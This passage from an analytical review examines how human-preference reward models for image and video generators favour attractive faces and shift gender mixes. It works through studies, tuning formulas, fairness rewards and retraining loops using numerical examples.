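The researchers then tested whether scorers show the same tendency. They used software to strengthen or weaken 40 features, one at a time, in 100 photographs of faces, which produced 16,000 images. For the prompt "a photo of a face", they measured how closely each scorer's output followed the strength of each edit. MPS, in the table below, is another scorer trained on human comparisons.

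| Scorer | Human judgements used in training | Feature with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |
| LAION-Aesthetics | Ratings of single images | Blond hair (+0.37) |
| ImageReward | Comparisons | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| MPS | Comparisons | Attractive (+0.49) |
| HPSv3 | Comparisons | Attractive (+0.52) |
| PickScore | Comparisons | Attractive (+0.64) |
| HPS v2.1 | Comparisons | Attractive (+0.68) |

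Attractiveness came first for four of the five scorers trained on comparisons, but not for the other two, CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics. Mannering and colleagues treat those two as controls without preference data and conclude that the pattern emerges only from training on human preferences. But LAION-Aesthetics also learned from human ratings, so CLIP is the only real control. The LAION-Aesthetics result suggests only that training on human ratings doesn't always lead a scorer to favor attractive faces. Many of those ratings came from photography contests, where composition and lighting matter a lot.

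The results for individual features are more relevant to gender. CLIP's scores fell as the software added lipstick (−0.31) and rose as it made a face more masculine (+0.28), whereas PickScore's scores rose with lipstick (+0.51). Since PickScore began as a CLIP model, people's choices may have reversed this association, although the study doesn't compare PickScore with its exact starting model. Mannering and colleagues also acknowledge that the editing software may have changed several features at once.

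The same reversal appears when the score guides generation. The researchers ran ReNO with HPS v2.1 on 300 images, using prompts for a face, an attractive face and an unattractive face. The person changed from a man to a woman in 61 images and from a woman to a man in 3. ImageReward and CLIP had the opposite effect on pictures of workers.

The two results can both be right, because a scorer may rate women higher in portraits and men higher in images of people at work. Similarly, a filter for beauty can raise women's share of a whole dataset without adding women engineers. But the experiments used different scorers as well as different prompts, so they can't show that any single scorer behaves both ways. Running HPS v2.1 and ImageReward on both sets of prompts would show whether either one does.

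Mannering and colleagues suggest that better instructions could make annotators favour attractive faces less. ImageReward's annotators were told to focus on fit, realism and harmlessness, and its scores depended least on attractiveness of the five models. Yet optimising for ImageReward turned more women into men than optimising for CLIP did. Instructions that reduce the effect of attractiveness on scores may therefore not reduce occupational gender stereotypes.

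### Votes on pictures of workers

Klassert and colleagues built a website where visitors voted on generated portraits of workers. Over one month, visitors compared image generators 459 times, seeing up to four images from each, and voted separately on bias, quality and fit to the prompt.

The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The table gives their more stable version of these ratings. The gender column describes all the images they generated and does not depend on the votes.

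| Generator | People shown | Rating for bias | Rating for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | About half women | 1114 | 868 |
| Midjourney v6.1 | Mostly men | 1024 | 1042 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Mostly men | 1010 | 971 |
| FLUX.1-dev | More women than men in English | 952 | 1176 |
| Playground v2.5 | Mostly men | 900 | 943 |

A higher bias rating means that voters judged the generator less biased. Klassert and colleagues observe that FLUX.1-dev leaned towards women but still received a low bias rating, and infer that the direction of gender bias does not significantly influence human preference. If that were true of quality votes in general, it would be evidence against the idea that reward models learn gender preferences from people.

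The inference is too weak to support that. It rests on one generator, without a statistical test, and it concerns the votes on bias. Someone who marks down a generator for showing too many women may still prefer a picture of a woman when choosing the better image. FLUX.1-dev also showed mostly White faces, which could have lowered its bias rating whatever its gender mix.

The quality votes also don't show whether people prefer a particular gender mix. FLUX.1-dev came first and the gender-balanced DALL-E 3 last, but the researchers suspect that voters liked FLUX.1-dev's photorealism. Five generators are too few to separate the effect of gender mix from that of visual style. A better test would have people choose between images from the same generator that differ mainly in the worker's gender.

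The study shows that voters' choice of generator depends heavily on the question they are asked. The ratings imply that FLUX.1-dev would win about 85% of contests against DALL-E 3 on quality but only about 28% on bias. Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and ImageReward contain overall preferences and no separate votes on gender balance, so training on them does not teach a reward model to favour the generator that voters consider fairer.

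### Do results from synthetic faces carry over?

Most of the evidence for gender gaps in reward models comes from generated pictures. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Mingyang Xu, 2026) shows why this evidence could be misleading. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in 54 generated faces and 210 real photographs in small steps, left the rest of each picture unchanged, and scored every version with LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2.

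On the generated faces, LAION-Aesthetics gave clearly higher scores to darker skin. Picking the highest-scoring of four versions shifted the skin tone about one step darker on a six-step scale. On the real photographs, this shift disappeared, and lighter skin scored slightly higher. An audit that used only generated faces would have reported a large bias in the wrong direction.

Among the other scorers, PickScore's effects mostly shrank on real photographs, while HPS v2 shifted selection towards darker skin on generated faces and lighter skin on real ones. For real faces, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore mainly gave lower scores to any change from the original picture. Their scores fell by a similar amount when the same change in lightness affected only the background, so their response had little to do with skin.

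A similar problem could affect comparisons by gender. If the generator used to make a counterfactual image set renders women slightly less convincingly than men, a scorer may give the images of women lower scores because of those flaws. The difference would then appear in the regression as a gender gap.

Xu states that the findings neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. The study never varied gender, and it used only the neutral text "a photo" for scorers that need a prompt, so it did not test associations between gender and jobs. Its method would also be hard to apply to gender. Software can change skin lightness without altering anything else, but changing a person's apparent gender alters the face, the hair and often the clothes.

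The objection also weakens some of the gender findings more than others. CausalFace shows faces without jobs, so the scorers rated the same faces for every occupation. A flaw that lowered all the women's scores by a fixed amount would shift every gap equally. That could explain why men scored higher even in some majority-female jobs, but not why the gaps vary with the share of women in each job. For the other two image sets, that pattern is also open to doubt, because a generator might draw women worse in jobs where its training data shows few of them.

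Some effects also appear in real photographs. HPSv3 gave higher scores to more attractive people in two collections of real faces, with a correlation of 0.35 in each. Mannering and colleagues used HPSv3 for this test because its training data included real images. Nobody has run an equivalent test for occupations, with real women and men photographed doing the same job.

Reward models mostly score generated images. If a generator draws women engineers badly and the reward model gives those images lower scores as a result, fewer women engineers will be selected, even if the reward model would have rated real photographs of them fairly. Whether the generator or the reward model is at fault may not matter much to a developer until they try to fix the problem. Better pictures of women engineers would fix a drawing flaw but would not remove a learned association between men and engineering.

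## Tuning a generator on human choices or on constructed labels

A reward model affects what users see once a developer tunes a generator to raise the scores that model gives its images. If pictures of men score slightly higher for the prompt "engineer", the tuned generator will show more men, and a simple formula gives a rough estimate of how many more. The formula is the same whether the preference came from people's choices or from constructed labels.

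### From a reward gap to a share of men

Developers rarely tune for the score alone, because a generator that only chases a score tends to end up with strange or repetitive images. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model and maximise

average score − β × distance from the original model

The distance (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as the tuned generator makes some images much more or less often than the original did. A large β therefore keeps the generator close to where it started. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the known solution:

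new probability of an image ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose that, for "engineer", every picture of a man scores Δ points higher than every picture of a woman. Then

new odds of a man = old odds × exp(Δ/β)

The table applies this to a generator that shows 80% men, or odds of 4 to 1.

| Δ/β | Odds multiplied by | Men after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 7.4 | 97% |
| +0.69 | 2 | 89% |
| 0 | 1 | 80% |
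| −0.69 | 1/2 | 67% |
| −1.39 | 1/4 | 50% |
| −2 | 1/7.4 | 35% |

With β = 1, a two-to-one preference for men (a gap of 0.69 points) raises the share of men from 80% to 89%. With β = 0.5, the same preference quadruples the odds and raises the share from 80% to 94%.

A neutral reward, with Δ = 0, leaves the generator at 80% men. Judges with no gender preference would therefore not correct a stereotype the generator already has. The reward has to favour women to bring the generated engineers closer to parity.

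But a reward that favours women equally in every job makes some stereotypes worse. The value of −1.39 that brings engineers to 50% men would also reduce the share of men among nurses from 10% to less than 3%. The difference between the two jobs would still shrink, from 70 percentage points to 47, but only because the share of men among engineers would fall so much.

In practice, images of the same gender get different scores, so the multiplier is the average of exp(score/β) over the pictures of men, divided by the same average over the pictures of women. High scores dominate these averages, so a reward model can shift the gender mix even if it gives men and women the same average score. For example, if β is 1, every picture of a woman scores 0, and pictures of men score +1 or −1 equally often, the average scores are equal but the share of men rises from 80% to 86%.

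All of this describes ideal tuning, and a real run may stop well short of it. Direct preference optimisation, which tunes a generator on preference labels without a separate reward model, is designed to reach the same solution.

### From people's choices to a tuned video generator

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender preferences from human choices to a generator's output. They studied videos of 42 everyday actions, such as baking, reading and lifting, rather than occupations.

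They first searched HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic for pairs in which someone had chosen between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman performing the same action. HPDv2 had usable pairs for 26 actions, and its annotators preferred the pictures of men for 18 of them. Pick-a-Pic had usable pairs for 18 actions, and its users preferred the pictures of women for 11 of them.

Neither result is strong evidence of a general preference. If a coin toss decided which gender people preferred for each action, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would come up about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. The counts also don't measure how strong each preference was.

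Cai and colleagues then tested the reward models. They used the image generator FLUX to make 100 pictures for every combination of action, ethnicity and gender, and scored each one against a description that left gender out, such as "an East Asian person is baking cookies". They report the gap between the average score for men and the average for women, in standard deviations, with positive values favouring men. The gap was −0.07 for CLIP, which they describe as the starting point of all the reward models they tested. It was +0.60 for HPSv2.0, which was trained on HPDv2.

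This is close to the before-and-after test that audits of occupations lack. It suggests that preference training can add a large preference for men that the starting model didn't have, but doesn't always do so. PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, had a gap of −0.12, and HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2.0, had one of −0.10. Neither differed significantly from CLIP (p = 0.41 and p = 0.62).

In the last step, the team tuned a faster version of the video generator VideoCrafter-2 with each reward model in turn. Their prompts named an ethnicity but no gender, and three vision-language models labelled the person in each video. On a check of 400 videos, these labels matched the majority of three human annotators 99% of the time for gender. The published score is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total, so

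share of men = (1 + score) / 2

The untuned generator scored 0.80, which means that about 90% of the people it showed were men.

### Labels made by a rule

Cai and colleagues also trained two reward models on constructed preference labels. They paired pictures of a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same action, then labeled the man as preferred in every pair of one dataset and the woman in every pair of the other. With 100 pictures of each gender for every action and ethnicity, this produced 2.94 million pairs that no person had judged. They added 537,660 pairs of pictures without faces from HPDv2, so human choices still had some influence on what these models rewarded.

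| Source of the labels | Reward model | Score gap, men minus women | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no tuning) | none | | 90% |
| People, HPDv2 | HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| People, Pick-a-Pic | PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Unreleased dataset | HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| Rule: prefer the man | Man-preferring | +1.53 | 98% |
| Rule: prefer the woman | Woman-preferring | −0.74 | 65% |

Which gender the labels favoured mattered more than whether people or a rule had supplied them. Tuning on Pick-a-Pic choices brought the generator almost as close to parity as tuning on labels that always favoured women, while tuning on HPDv2 choices moved it almost as far away from parity as tuning on labels that always favoured men. The makers of HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic didn't intend either result, whereas a developer who writes a rule knows in advance which way it will shift the generator.

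HPSv2.1 came closest to parity, but that result is weak evidence about human choice because the model's training data are not public. Nobody outside the project can check what people preferred or whether someone had balanced the pairs.

The team chose not to train a gender-neutral reward model. They argue that, with a generator so skewed towards men, a neutral reward would reinforce the imbalance or, at best, preserve it.

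The starting skew toward men doesn't seem to come from the training videos. Cai and colleagues counted people doing the 42 actions in WebVid-10M, a large collection of these videos, and found a slight majority of women. They suspect that the skew came from an image generator trained earlier. If so, curating the videos more carefully would not have removed it.

### How far the video results can be trusted

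The score gaps predict the direction of every change in the table but not its size. Tuning with the woman-preferring model divided the odds of a man by almost 5. HPSv2.1's gap is less than a seventh as large, so with the same β the formula predicts about 88% men, but the actual figure was 61%.

One reason may be that the published gaps are measured in standard deviations, which hides how widely each model's raw scores vary. Another is that HPSv2.1, which Mannering and colleagues found to favour attractive faces, may reward a feature that tends to accompany women. A reward model could then have a small gap on FLUX's pictures and still push a video generator strongly towards women.

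The effect also depends on how a developer uses the reward model. T2V-Turbo-V1 is a public video generator made by tuning VideoCrafter-2 with HPSv2.1 and two other reward models. Its share of men was 92%, compared with 88% for VideoCrafter-2. Tuning with HPSv2.1 was therefore followed by a large fall in the share of men in one project and a small rise in another. The other two reward models may explain the difference, but a given set of human choices may not have the same effect in every generator.

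For occupational stereotypes, the table's most serious limitation is that it gives one share for all the actions together. A share of 65% men could mean 65% for both sweeping and lifting, or 30% for sweeping and 100% for lifting. Cai and colleagues name baking, sleeping and sweeping among the actions that moved towards women under the woman-preferring model, and baking and sweeping are household chores that people already associate with women. The overall share could therefore have moved towards parity while some actions became more stereotyped, as in the example of the nurses.

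There is less evidence on still images. Mannering and colleagues report that generators tuned on human-preference models produced faces that were younger and more often female. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), which presents a method for tuning on Pick-a-Pic, warns that gender stereotypes in the dataset may lead to "overly feminized" images for neutral prompts. This fits the result for PickScore, but the paper doesn't measure the effect. A generator that produces more women in portraits also wouldn't necessarily produce more women when prompted for engineers.

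None of these experiments tuned a generator on the choices of people asked to judge gender balance. Klassert and colleagues collected such judgements and argue that developers need human preferences to make fairer generators, but they gathered far too few votes to train on. The existing experiments compare people who had no gender goal with a rule designed only for that goal, so they can't show whether people or a rule would do better with the same goal.

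### Rewarding a balanced set

A fixed preference for women suits engineers but not nurses. Some researchers have instead tried fairness rewards, which depend on what else the generator produced for the same prompt. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, present one called Fair-GRPO. The generator makes a group of images for a prompt, software labels the gender in each, and every image receives the reward

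log(number showing the other gender / number showing this gender)

If 12 of 16 pictures of engineers show men, each picture of a woman gets a reward of about +1.1 and each picture of a man gets −1.1. If 15 of 16 pictures of nurses show women, the one picture of a man gets +2.7. With eight men and eight women, every reward is zero. Tuning then makes images with above-average rewards more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The feedback comes from software, but people helped annotate the pictures that trained the gender classifier.

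Chen and colleagues measured the results with an index from 0 to 1 that combines diversity in gender, age and race. It rose from 0.52 to 0.68 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.66 to 0.79 for version 1.5. These figures can't be converted into a share of women, and the prompts described traits, as in "a professional person", rather than jobs.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) did test occupations in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*. They also show why a reward for balance has to compare several images. In one experiment, software gave each picture a "man" score and a "woman" score that added up to 1, and the reward counted both equally. Every picture therefore got the same reward, and tuning changed nothing.

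Their own method scores a set of images by counting only the best score for each gender. Adding a second man to a set that already contains one therefore adds little to the reward, much less than adding the first woman. With two images per set and unambiguous labels, the reward is the number of genders that appear. A generator that shows 80% men averages 1.32, and one at parity averages 1.5, the highest possible.

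Onoda and colleagues tuned one copy of FLUX.1-dev with this set reward and another with a version of the count reward from Fair-GRPO. They then generated 16 images for each of 200 occupations that neither copy had trained on. The table shows their fairness scores converted into the split between the two genders across all the images.

| Reward | Prompts used in tuning | Overall split | Occupations showing both genders |
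|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 65 to 35 | 52% |
| Count | "a person" | 71 to 29 | 57% |
| Set | "a person" | 65 to 35 | 52% |
| Count | Other occupations | about 62 to 38 | 61% |
| Set | Other occupations | about 60 to 40 | 56% |

Tuning on prompts for "a person" failed because FLUX.1-dev mostly showed women for those prompts but mostly men for occupations. In a sample of the "a person" prompts, 91% of the images showed women, so the fairness rewards pushed the model towards men. It already showed men in 65% of images for occupations, and the count reward increased that share. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using the count reward with "a person" prompts also widened the gender split for occupations from 59–41 to 70–30, according to one of the team's three classifiers. An automated reward explicitly aimed at parity can therefore increase an imbalance if the developer tunes on the wrong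 prompts.

Tuning on occupations worked better but did little for individual jobs, as the last column shows. Even after tuning on other occupations, about two in five sets of 16 showed only women or only men. A generator at parity in every occupation would show both genders in practically every set. The set reward gave a more even overall split, but the count reward did more to put both genders in the same occupation, which matters more for stereotypes.

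These methods have particular trouble with the most stereotyped jobs, because they can only reward images that the generator already makes. If it never draws a woman for "plumber", the method has no picture of a woman plumber to reward. The formula for ideal tuning implies the same limit, since a probability of zero multiplied by any number is still zero. A developer may first have to fine-tune the generator on pictures of women in those jobs.

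The gender labels are unlikely to be the main problem, since two of the classifiers agreed on about 98% of FLUX.1-dev's images. Onoda and colleagues didn't have people check the results.

### Retraining on images that people picked

Human choices can also change a generator without anyone intending to tune it. Midjourney typically shows four images for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset that developers can train on, includes images that users picked this way. A generator trained on them learns something about users' preferences, and users then choose among its images.

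Ferbach and colleagues analysed this loop mathematically. In each round, people choose one of several images, with high-scoring images more likely to be chosen, and the next generator trains only on the chosen images. If people choose from a very large number of images, each round multiplies an image's probability by a factor proportional to exp(score). After t rounds, the result is the same as tuning the original generator once with β = 1/t. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to tuning with β = 0.1, even though nobody has built a reward model.

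Suppose a generator starts at 80% men for "engineer" and users moderately prefer men, favouring a man over a woman by two to one, other things being equal. If they choose from four images each time, the share of men rises to 87% after one round of tuning on their choices, 92% after two, 95% after three and 98% after five, leaving almost no women.

Variety narrows because each round removes more of the low-scoring images than the high-scoring ones and adds no new kinds of image. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the differences in score eventually vanish, leaving only images with the highest score the original generator could reach. This can skew the gender mix even if men and women score the same on average, because the final mix depends on who appears in the few top-scoring images. For example, if sharper pictures score higher and the sharpest pictures of engineers happen to show men, almost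 all the women will disappear.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found the same drift in a small experiment. It repeatedly retrained a generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and selected images according to preferences between the categories. Aeroplanes, the most preferred category, took up a growing share of the output.

People's preferences may also change as they see more generated images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the mathematical model. When each generator trains only on images that users picked, whatever has an early advantage eventually takes over, so the outcome depends on the starting point. For occupations, this would mean that users who mostly see male engineers come to prefer them, and their choices lead the next generator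 to produce more. The experiment by Kay and colleagues, in which people leaned towards the expected gender, makes this plausible, but nobody has shown it happening with an image generator and real users.

Fresh data can stop the collapse. Ferbach and colleagues show that if each round also includes real images, the generator's output stays within a limited distance of them but still shifts towards what people prefer. Wei and colleagues find that with enough reference data, the process reaches the same stable mix wherever it starts, and propose a way to choose the data and its weight in training.

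The generator's share of men then depends heavily on the gender mix of the reference data. In the example with four images per choice, suppose half of each round's training data comes from a fixed collection in which 80% of the engineers are men. The generator's share of men settles at about 86%. If curators balance that collection so that half of its engineers are women, the share settles at about 62%, even though users still favour men by two to one.
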